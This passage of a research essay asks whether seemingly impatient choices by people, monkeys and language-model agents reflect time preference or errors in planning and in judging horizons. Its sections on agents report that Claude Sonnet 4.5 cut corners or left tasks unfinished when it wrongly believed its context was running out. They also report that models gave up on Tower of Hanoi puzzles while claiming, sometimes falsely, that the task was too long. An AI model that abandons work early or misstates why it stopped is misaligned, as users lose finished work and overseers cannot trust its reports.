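It also bears on as-if discounting, the theory that a patient agent discounts because distant payoffs are hard to imagine. That theory predicts more patience when both payoffs move further away, but the opposite happened in the mirrors. The mirrors contain no distant payoffs, and Enke and colleagues conclude that such theories can't explain their results without some reinterpretation.

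### Saving when the experimenter sets the payoffs

A mirror involves a single valuation, whereas saving for later life takes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes what is left for the next, so there are more chances to plan badly. Experimenters can remove time preference from saving decisions by giving subjects an income over several periods and paying them by a known formula for what they spend in each.

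Suppose a subject has 20 coins to spend over two periods and earns points in each period equal to ten times the square root of the number of coins spent. Spending 10 and 10 earns 63.2 points, while spending 16 and 4 earns 60. If the experimenter converts the total into money at the end of the session, early points are worth no more than late ones, so the second plan is a mistake. An observer who assumed the subject planned perfectly would calculate an enacted discount factor of 0.5, the value at which 16 and 4 would be the best split.

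Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009), in *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments*, had subjects live through several such financial lifetimes. The subjects saved too little at first, as many people seem to do outside the laboratory, but learned to save optimally within four lifetimes.

It's hard to see how a time preference could produce this learning, because practice should reduce planning errors without changing what people want. The learning is also evidence against two objections to the method. Subjects might not bother to avoid mistakes that lose them little (about 5% for the bad plan in the example above), or they might ignore the formula and follow their own ideas about prudent spending. Neither fits well with subjects who ended up at the optimum.

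A worker saves for retirement only once and so resembles a subject in the first of the four lifetimes. The later lifetimes may have little to do with real saving, which limits the result as a forecast of how people save. I think the result is still useful for diagnosis, because people who get only one attempt never have the chance to correct the error, and their undersaving may look like impatience for their whole lives.

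Averages can also hide which people make the mistakes. Duffy and Li (2016), in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, varied how income arrived over the lifetime and found that subjects on average spent too much early and too little late under every profile. In the best-fitting model, some people spent optimally given what they had and others spent their income as it came in, so a single discount factor fitted to the average would describe neither type.

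In their second study, Brown and colleagues added real temptation to the saving problem by rewarding thirsty subjects with sips of a drink instead of money. Some subjects drank right after deciding, and others drank after a delay. The group that drank immediately overspent more. Both groups had to plan, so poor planning alone should have affected them about equally.

This comparison fills a gap in the first study, which involved no real immediate temptation because subjects couldn't spend their earnings until they left the laboratory. Several studies of real saving had estimated β at about 0.6 to 0.7, which makes a sip now worth roughly 1.4 to 1.7 sips later. The estimates from the drinks study fell in that range, but those from the money study did not. The two studies are therefore compatible. People undersave at first because the problem is hard, and they overspend when the reward is immediate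 and they badly want it.

The drink might still have interfered with planning. A thirsty person who is seconds away from a sip may calculate worse without valuing later sips any less. Thirst itself can't explain the difference, because the subjects who had to wait were thirsty too, but anticipating an immediate sip might. Researchers could check by letting both groups practice until the waiting group made no more mistakes, then seeing whether the other group still overspent.

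### Delays that come after the reward

Experimenters can't explain the payoffs to animals, so they have to teach the task by repetition, and the animals may learn a different task from the one intended. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between a small drink soon and a larger drink a few seconds later. The experimenter adds a pause after the small drink so that every trial lasts equally long and choosing the small drink saves no time. Choosing the larger drink therefore always gives the monkey more to drink per minute. Monkeys often choose the smaller one, and researchers have usually called this impulsive.

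In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) studied four rhesus monkeys. The monkeys seemed to discount very steeply, with a drink losing half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, depending on the monkey. Every trial lasted six seconds, followed by a one-second break.

Suppose one of these monkeys can have 97 microliters after one second or 175 after four. Each choice takes seven seconds in all, so the larger drink yields 25 microliters a second and the smaller one about 14. But if the monkey acts as though only two seconds follow either drink, the smaller one seems to yield 32.3 microliters a second (97/3) and the larger one 29.2 (175/6). The monkey will take the smaller drink, even though it is trying to get the most per second and has no time preference.

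In general, if r is the size of a reward, D the delay before it and w the time that the animal thinks will follow it, the apparent rate of reward is

r / (D + w) = (1/w) × r / (1 + D/w).

The factor 1/w is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dropping it leaves the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with a steepness of k = 1/w. An animal that underestimates the pause therefore makes exactly the same choices as one that discounts hyperbolically. Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys chose as if about 1.3 to 2.6 seconds followed each drink, when the true average, including the break, was about four.

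Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden separated the two explanations in 2013 with three experiments (reviewed in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014). They first shuffled the pauses so that their length no longer depended on the monkey's choice. If the monkeys had known which pause belonged to which drink, this should have changed their choices, but it didn't.

Next, they gave the monkeys the same small extra drink at the end of every pause, whichever option the monkeys had chosen. This made the monkeys choose the larger drink more often. With trials of equal length, the extra drink arrives at the same moment for both options, so it adds equally to their value and shouldn't change an ordinary discounter's choice. But it does give the monkey a reason to notice when the pause ends.

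In the third experiment, both options had the same pause, which the researchers varied from zero to ten seconds. The longer the pause, the less steeply the monkeys seemed to discount. An animal that cared only about the delay before each drink would have ignored the pause. The monkeys took it into account only partly, and the pause length that best explained their choices was always shorter than the real one.

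In an earlier experiment, Pearson and colleagues (2010) made the pause visible. Each option appeared as a bar whose length showed the total time, with a line marking when the drink would come. The bar shrank as time passed. With this display, the monkeys also chose the larger drink more often. The drinks and delays were the same as before, and only the monkeys' information had changed.

Namboodiri and colleagues accept that the monkeys failed to connect the pauses with their choices, but they doubt that misjudged time explains everything. Animals can time intervals from milliseconds to minutes too accurately to make errors this large. Earlier studies that varied the time between trials also found no such clear effect on discounting.

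The best explanation is probably that the monkeys could time the pause but didn't learn that it mattered. Kacelnik and Bateson proposed in 1996 that a reward prompts an animal to learn what led up to it, so the animal never connects what happens afterward with its choice. That would explain why a small drink at the end of the pause had such an effect. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* offers a related explanation, in which the animal tracks time more precisely while it can still influence the outcome and less precisely once the reward has come. If so, neglecting the pause is an efficient use of attention, and a monkey could do it without being bad at planning in general.

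### What foraging tasks add

If monkeys seem impatient because part of the usual task is hard for them to learn, they should do better in a task whose timing is easier to grasp. Blanchard and Hayden gave their four monkeys such a task in the same sessions as the usual one. A monkey could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds. The drink started at 333 microliters and shrank by about 22 each time. The monkey could also leave, wait 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds without a drink, and start again with a full patch.

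The best policy is to leave once the next drink would yield less per second than the average over the whole cycle. With the stated delays and a one-second break between trials, this means taking about eight drinks when leaving takes 4.8 seconds and about ten when it takes 12.8. A steep discounter would stay much longer, because the drinks in the next patch are so delayed.

All four monkeys left close to the best time, and far earlier than their discount rates from the choice task predicted. After Blanchard and Hayden excluded some apparently accidental departures, three monkeys stayed slightly too long and the fourth showed no measurable error. A monkey's discount rate on a given day was also unrelated to how long it overstayed that day. A stable time preference should have affected behavior in both tasks.

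Blanchard and Hayden conclude that foraging is the better measure of true time preference, but that may go too far. Monkeys evolved to forage, and they could be following a good rule of thumb that makes them look patient only in this task. The rule would have to be fairly flexible, since all four monkeys stayed longer when leaving took longer, but it needn't involve weighing the future in any general way. The comparison does establish that the steep discount rates from the choice task are not a fixed property of the monkey.

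*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that rats favor the immediate reward in both settings, which in foraging means staying in a patch too long. Difficulty with pauses after the reward therefore can't fully explain the bias in rats.

Chimpanzees may understand the pauses better than monkeys do. Sato, Sakai and Hirata (2021), in *Computerized intertemporal choice task in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with/without postreward delay*, tested four chimpanzees, first with pauses that made all trials equally long and then without pauses. With the pauses, all four preferred the larger reward. Without them, choosing the smaller reward let a chimpanzee start the next trial sooner, and two of the four switched to it and earned more per minute as a result. Someone counting only choices of the larger reward would have thought those two had become impulsive,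 when they had adapted to the new task. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the study had only four animals and some limitations that Sato and colleagues acknowledge.

Animals can also wait too long. In *Self-control* (2026), Suter, Radford and Houston calculated how long an animal should wait for a larger portion of food, given how much energy it uses and how long it takes to eat. For common marmosets in one well-known experiment, the break-even point was about six seconds, but the marmosets waited about 14 on average. By the usual standard the extra eight seconds count as self-control, but in this model the animals lost energy by waiting that long. The model leaves out the time between trials on the grounds that many animals ignore it, so it assumes what the monkey experiments set out to test. Suter and colleagues propose scoring animals by how close they come to the best waiting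 time instead of by how long they wait, which would at least stop researchers from treating every extra second as a sign of greater ability.

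## Do language models look ahead, and do they act on what they see?

Researchers could only infer from the monkeys' choices which delays the animals took into account. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read which future steps the models considered in writing. A model can write about a future step that has no effect on its move, and such a step doesn't count toward its lookahead depth.

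Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured how far models looked ahead in a board game called four-in-a-row and whether looking ahead affected their moves. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer online than chess, which makes it harder for a model to play from memory.

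In the tournament, 27 models (counting some twice because they played at two reasoning settings) each played four games against every opponent, 1,404 games in all. The analysis covers 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models with complete traces, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B. It excludes proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because they return only summaries of their reasoning.

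### Turning reasoning into a tree

GPT-5 converted each trace into a *search tree* of the moves the player had considered. The first level holds the moves the player might make now, the second the opponent's replies, the third the player's answers to those replies, and so on. To check the trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the hand transcription exactly in 75% of them and had the right maximum depth in 98.6%, so the depth figures are reliable.

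The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 moves depending on the model, counting both players' moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues had earlier estimated a depth of four to six moves for people playing the same game, with better players looking further ahead.

Chen and colleagues warn that the two figures come from different procedures. The human trees are inferred from the moves people made, so they would not include a line of play that someone imagined and then ignored. The models' trees include everything the models wrote, whether or not they used it. This difference favors the models, although a model might also consider moves without writing them down.

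Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B did better at high reasoning effort than at medium, and since the network was the same, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. Win rate depended on the breadth of the search, meaning the number of different first moves a model considered. Among models with equal breadth, greater depth made no detectable difference to the win rate.

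### How much later positions count

Chen and colleagues then looked for the rule that best predicted each model's moves from its trees. All the rules use a score h(s), which estimates how good a position s looks for the player. It rewards pieces near the center and unblocked lines of two, three or four, with weights fitted to each model's own choices. The rules differ in which positions they score:

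- The *myopic* rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree.
- The *full-tree* rule scores only the positions where the branches end. It then works backward, assuming that the player always picks the highest value and the opponent the lowest.
- The *discount* rule mixes the two.

The formula for the discount rule is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ V(next),

where V(next) is the highest value among the following positions if it is the player's turn and the lowest if it is the opponent's. At the end of a branch, V(s) is just h(s). With γ = 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule.

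Suppose move A leads to a position with a score of 5, which the opponent's best reply would lower to 1. Move B leads to a position with a score of 4, which the best reply would lower to 3. The myopic rule favors A and the full-tree rule favors B. Under the discount rule, A is worth 5 − 4γ and B is worth 4 − γ, so the rule favors A when γ is below 1/3 and B when γ is above it. Under all three rules, the choice is random, with the probability of each move proportional to e raised to its value. A myopic player would therefore choose A 73% of the time and a full-tree player 12%.

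The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all thirteen models that had enough usable data. On turns where only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search was the better predictor of human players' moves.

The score right after a move and the score three moves later both estimate who will win, and γ is the weight on the later estimate. An ordinary discount factor near zero would describe an extremely impatient agent, but γ can't be a time preference here, because the scores are not rewards and only winning counts. Even a player in a great hurry to win would have to use the later positions to find the quickest win.

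The fitted value also depends on the scoring formula. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a more general one, which counts how many pieces each side has in every possible line of four, γ was 0 for ten of the 13 models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the others, with the highest value for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Economists face a worse version of this problem when they estimate discount factors, because the estimates depend on what they assume about payoffs. But the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models under the new formula.

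A myopic player will block an opponent's line of three, without looking ahead to the losing move, if its score heavily penalizes such a line. The score then plays the same role as the critic in Kim and colleagues' model, which may partly explain why γ came out near zero. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more.

### Cutting the reasoning out

A rule that predicts a model's moves may not describe what caused them. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of three models' written reasoning, had each model choose again from what was left, and counted how often the move changed. They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, but deleting only those had little effect on the move. They then removed all the reasoning about one candidate move and put some of it back. The table gives the rate for each model.

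| Reasoning deleted, besides the final decision | When it concerned the chosen move | When it concerned the most-discussed rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything except paragraphs that imagine only the player's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also kept | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

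Removing the written case for a move often led the model to choose another, so the written reasoning matters. But restoring the paragraphs about the first move eliminated nearly all of this effect, and restoring the opponent's replies made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

That conclusion may be a little too strong. The restored paragraphs can include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which a model may have written after working through the replies. Such a verdict would preserve the result of the deeper analysis even after the analysis was removed. So the experiment shows that the models don't need the deeper text when they choose a move, but that text could still have shaped the verdict. The fitted rules are evidence against this, because verdicts based on deep analysis should have made the full-tree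 rule predict better, but this evidence holds only if the scoring formula is roughly right. Deleting the deeper lines as the model produces them, before it reaches a verdict, would be a cleaner test.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. The networks may be bad at carrying values back up a tree whose parts are scattered over a long text. They may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing the positions at the ends of branches. Or ignoring the deeper positions may be sensible, because a model that loses track of an imaginary board after a few moves would evaluate those positions unreliably.

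Researchers could test the last explanation, which resembles Gabaix and Laibson's as-if discounting, by giving a model the correct board after every move it imagines. A model that had been sensibly cautious should then start to use the deeper positions, while one that simply reacts to threats should play as before.

### Changing only the planner

Another way to test whether planning causes short-sighted choices is to change only the planning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts. A film might link to its director, for example, and the director to a place of birth. The agent starts from something named in the question and follows one link at a time until it reaches an answer. Every network contained a path to the right answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

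Wang and colleagues kept the language model and the scores for individual steps the same and varied only how the agent used them:

- *Greedy* choice takes the link with the best score right now.
- *Beam search* keeps several partial paths and drops those with the lowest total score so far.
- *Lookahead* simulates a few steps beyond each link before choosing.

They also built traps into the task by adding first steps that had a high immediate score but led to a bad part of the network. The greedy agent fell for them 55.6% of the time and the lookahead agent 23.6%. Beam search did worst, at 71.9%. It considers more paths than the greedy agent does but ranks them by the same short-sighted scores.

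Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of paths solves this problem in general. For example, an agent might choose between waiting three steps for 10 points and taking one of five options that pay 2 to 6 points immediately. If it keeps only the best three paths after each step, it drops the waiting path after the first step, because waiting has earned nothing so far, and never finds the 10 points. Keeping six paths would help here, but not in a task with more options that pay immediately.

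Almost all of the loss in performance came from the first step. When Wang and colleagues forced the agent to start correctly, the three methods performed equally well, and when they forced it into a trap, all three failed. An observer who saw only the choices would infer a lower discount factor for the greedy agent than for the lookahead agent, even though both used the same model and had the same goal.

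A fourth method, FLARE, did better still. It simulates whole paths, uses their outcomes to revise its estimate of the first step, takes only that step and then plans again. It fell into 17.8% of the traps. On the hardest of three sets of questions, its accuracy averaged 71.8%, compared with 66.5% for lookahead and 59.8% for greedy choice. This comparison isolates planning less well than the others, because FLARE uses a language model to compare complete paths instead of adding up scores for single steps. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better evaluation rather than better planning.

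The study also doesn't establish that language models plan greedily on their own. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning amounts to greedy choice, but in their experiment the surrounding program imposed greedy choice. One of their results suggests that training can provide much of the external planner's benefit. In simulated household chores, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an agent with FLARE and 61.3% for a standard prompted agent.

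The question-answering experiments used two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Newer models may need less help. *Embo-Harness* (2026) had models of the GPT-6 generation control a robot, with or without an extra call to a model that first broke the task into subtasks. The extra planning took time and brought no improvement. However, it only produced a list of subtasks, while Wang and colleagues found that comparing simulated outcomes helped. Robot tasks may also depend more on accurate movement than on foresight.

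### Planning without writing anything down

When an agent can't write out its reasoning, it has to do all its planning inside the neural network. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how far ahead models can plan this way. The test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a center. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path there from the center.

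The branches look alike, so the model can't tell from the first few links which one is correct. It has to trace the whole branch, so the branch's length sets the required lookahead depth. The puzzle doesn't test patience, because it has only one right answer and no smaller reward to take early.

A tiny network trained from scratch reached a depth of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, reached five without examples and seven with a few examples in the prompt. Training might get GPT-5.4 past seven, but the public can't train it further. These figures are generous because a model counted as passing a depth if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

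Larger models handled many branches much better than long ones. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved three-step puzzles with ten branches, which the tiny network could not solve at all, but it failed at four steps no matter how few branches there were.

Models seem to be limited mainly by whether they can discover a method. Those trained directly on puzzles of six to eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. Earlier work trained small networks to plan at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy and hard puzzles. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backward from the target, the models solved puzzles of 20 steps, the longest in the study, after only 20 rounds of training.

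The same model can therefore have a lookahead depth of five when it must answer at once and 20 or more when it can write out its reasoning. If an experiment on sooner and later rewards allows only an immediate answer, the model may seem impatient because it lacks room to plan. Comparing its choices with and without written reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the reasoning can also change the preference itself, or at least its expression, as it did in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire.

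Lookahead inside a network can also vary from one word to the next. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word in advance and if suppressing that representation changes both the later word and the words leading up to it. A representation that doesn't influence the earlier words doesn't qualify. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction for written reasoning.

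Earlier research had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, the model internally represented "rabbit" before starting the line, and when researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues gave the same rhyme to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It also produced a good rhyme but chose the rhyming word only at the end of the line. In programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within a single answer. A single number for a model's lookahead depth is therefore a simplification, and a model that failed to look ahead in one task may look ahead in another.

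### The strongest models of late 2026

Unwritten planning has improved quickly since the star-graph study. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured it by how long people take on tasks that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. In June 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, reached about three minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly once a year. On that trend, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028.

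GPT-6 Astra passed that mark within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, based on tests from September 2026. The estimate is rough because the tests were too easy to show where Astra fails. It got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks. To get a usable number, the testers added ten imaginary sets of harder tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

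The scores on individual tasks don't depend on that assumption. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, whereas GPT-5.5 got 63% of these tasks right. Astra also scored higher on chess puzzles (78% against 34%) and on the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning (70% against 37%). Some of the gain could come from a new prompt, not given to GPT-5.5, that told Astra to answer at once. Following a chain of lookups is somewhat different from solving the star puzzle, but both take a series of unwritten steps, so seven steps is probably no longer the limit for the best models. There is still some limit, since Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus.

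Different network designs might raise it further. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied small models that pass internal states from step to step instead of words. The researchers made pairs of puzzles that differed only in where two links led, then copied an internal state from one puzzle into the other. In one design, this redirected the answer in a way that suggests the model was searching forward through the links, sometimes covering more than one per step. That design also handled longer chains than the alternatives.

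The change is even larger when models are allowed to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. The myopia that Chen and colleagues found in models from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models now, and a short-sighted choice by Astra is less likely to be a planning error than the same choice by DeepSeek-R1.

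However, high scores don't show how Astra plans. It could be comparing the ends of long branches, or it could have become so good at judging positions that it rarely needs to. These possibilities would lead to different behavior in a task where positions are hard to judge and the consequences arrive late. Extracting search trees could help distinguish them, but this requires complete reasoning traces, which only the developers have for most proprietary models.

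## Do agents know how much time or budget they have left?

The patient agent that took 6 points over 10 because it believed only two steps remained was wrong about its horizon. An agent can also stop too early because it overestimates how much of its time or budget a task will take. Suppose a language model has 100,000 tokens left. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a model can read and write only so many in one task.) It can give a quick answer worth 6 points, or work out a full answer worth 10 points, which takes 80,000 tokens. If it runs out before finishing, it gets nothing. It should attempt the full answer if

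10 × P(tokens needed ≤ tokens left) > 6,

that is, if it puts its chance of finishing above 60%. In fact it would certainly finish. But an agent that believes only 70,000 tokens remain will give the quick answer, and so will one that believes the full answer takes 110,000. An agent that is merely unsure, and puts its chances at 55%, should do the same.

An agent that overestimates how much time or budget it has left, or underestimates what the task takes, will start on full answers that it can't finish. Discounting can't cause this mistake, because it only makes the later payoff less attractive. Holding out too long for a full answer is therefore evidence of a wrong belief or a planning error, while stopping too early could also result from impatience.

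### Rushing with room to spare

Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, noticed in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently as it approached the limit of its *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even if plenty remained. According to Cognition, the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left", and its wrong estimates were very precise. The behavior became known as "context anxiety", a term that describes what models do and write rather than a feeling.

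Cognition stopped the model from taking shortcuts by turning on a larger context window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000.

This is good evidence that the model had a wrong belief about its horizon. The remedy gave the model no new skill and no new reason to value a finished task, so neither poor planning nor impatience explains why it worked. The experiment on monkeys that made the pause after each drink visible used the same logic. The remedy also counts against the explanation that long contexts themselves are the problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) links long contexts to premature and uncertain answers from search agents, but the cap kept Cognition's contexts from growing. Still, this was an engineering fix and not a controlled experiment, and the larger window may have changed something else about how the model ran.

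### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of context anxiety, tested six models on 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles. In this puzzle, one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The puzzles in the study took from 7 to 4,095 moves. A panel of other models then searched the six models' written reasoning for statements that the task was too big for the available space.

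Such statements accompanied 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66% of DeepSeek R1's, 42% of Kimi K2 Thinking's, and between 5% and 20% of those of the other three models. Context anxiety became known through Sonnet 4.5, but that model was not especially prone to it here, at 11%.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution takes. In runs where models wrote that a puzzle was too long, they overestimated by about 24%, and in the other runs they underestimated by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after answering. A model that has written that a puzzle is too long may then give a high estimate to stay consistent, so the figures don't show that models overestimated before they gave up.

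Runs with such statements were also 15 percentage points less accurate, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. When they succeeded, their answers were 54% longer. Both differences could have the same cause, because a model that has lost track of the disks may write more, including complaints about the length, and then fail. Some of the complaints may have been justified. The study treats every puzzle as well within the models' limits, which were typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. But if writing down a move takes ten tokens, 4,095 moves take about 41,000, and a model that works through them all and then repeats them in its answer needs about 82,000.

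In the study's most informative experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such statements. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, and the test puzzles had odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of these statements fell from 63% to 34%. If giving up had been the main reason for failure, the model should now have solved many more puzzles, but it solved only two of 30, up from one. With five disks, the rate fell from 28% to 12%, and the model solved 25 puzzles, up from 23. The model therefore probably lacked the ability to solve most of the seven-disk puzzles it failed, even when it wrote that it lacked space, so an agent's explanation for stopping can be as unreliable as an observer's.

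### Underestimating what a task will cost

It is cleaner to measure an agent's beliefs about its budget separately from its behavior. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BAGEN*. They let an agent carry out a task with no budget limit and recorded what it used at every turn. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Because the run was already over, the researchers knew the right answer, and the questions couldn't use up any of the budget being measured.

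Five models were tested this way in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, searching for answers to questions, repairing software, and managing a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

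An agent with the opposite of context anxiety would overestimate how much time or budget it had left. It would start things it couldn't finish and would look reckless rather than impatient.

Agents' success at a task was only weakly correlated with how accurately they estimated its cost (about 0.35). In the search setting, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (75.8%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6's predicted ranges contained the true cost more often (36.5% of the time, versus 23.1% for Opus). Showing that an agent can solve a problem therefore doesn't establish that it can predict the cost.

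Each "true" usage figure comes from a single run, and another attempt from the same point might have used more or less. This makes individual estimates look worse than they are, but chance alone is unlikely to push the errors in all 20 combinations in the same direction. The design can't show whether the errors affect behavior, because the agents had no budget to protect when they acted. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping every run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models could therefore make useful judgments when asked.

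### Holding out past the deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) varied what agents knew about the remaining time and measured what they did. Two copies of a model negotiated a job contract, one as the employer and one as the candidate. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up as much time as it would take to say aloud. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, they also saw the number of seconds left at every turn.

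Showing GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Opening offers were equally good for the two sides combined whether or not the agents could see the time, but agents that could see it were far more likely to accept an offer.

The same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of minutes. Messages in the timed negotiations averaged about 90 words, or 36 seconds, so the time limits allowed roughly seven to ten messages. The agents could therefore bargain well enough and had enough turns. Impatience can't explain the failures either, because an impatient negotiator would have settled sooner. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't perfect, because a message limit also removes the need to keep messages short.

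It is harder to tell whether the agents lost track of the time, forgot the deadline or failed to act on what they knew. Follow-up experiments with three models tested different additions to every turn. The table shows how many percentage points each addition changed the share of deals by, compared with stating the limit once.

| Added at every turn | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
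| A reminder of the original time limit | +7.3 | +4.4 | −2.7 |
| An instruction to work out the remaining time | +12.4 | +34.0 | −2.0 |
| The remaining time (two separate batches) | +28.0, +27.0 | +20.7, +22.0 | +9.0, +19.0 |

A reminder of the deadline worked less well than the countdown for all three agents, which suggests that forgetting the deadline was not their only problem. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did best when it was told to work out the time for itself. It could evidently make a useful estimate, but without the instruction it either didn't make one or didn't act on it. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini.

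In another variation, GPT-5.1-chat-latest saw a note at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. It made more deals with this note than with the countdown, even though the note contained no figures, so its difficulty was not only in knowing the exact time. But the note was also an instruction to hurry, which an agent can follow without any belief about how much time is left.

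Some other models made almost no deals in either condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's deal rate, for instance, never rose above 4%. The experiment can't show whether such a model misjudges time or negotiates badly under these rules.

### Working for a set time

Newer models differ widely in how well they control their own time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to programming, office work and AI research. Every prompt ended by asking the agent to "work on this task for a full {N} {unit}", such as 20 minutes, with the goal "to complete the task to the best of your ability". Each agent did each task at three requested durations, each typically four times the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and nothing stopped them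 at the requested time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Finished earlier than that | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Finished later than that | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical factor by which they missed the request | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.86 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

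When asked for the longest duration on each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the requested duration. When asked for the shortest, it overran 79% of the time, at a median of 1.8 times the request. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the request. The requested duration had much more effect on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. An early stop therefore usually means that Fable treated the task as finished, rather than that it was rushing.

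Some of Fable's overruns look like errors about time. When asked to take 75 seconds on one chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then counted the 75 seconds from that moment and answered after 15 minutes.

Fable ran in Claude Code, while the other two ran in Codex. These programs, called *harnesses*, give a model its tools and carry out its commands, so they could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. They scored how closely working time followed the request, from 0 if it didn't change with the request to 1 if it changed in proportion. Fable scored 0.07 in Claude Code and 0.23 in Codex, while Astra scored 0.78 in Claude Code and 0.92 in Codex. The harness mattered a little, but most of the difference came from the models. It's unclear from this test whether Fable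 misjudges time or reads the request as non-binding.

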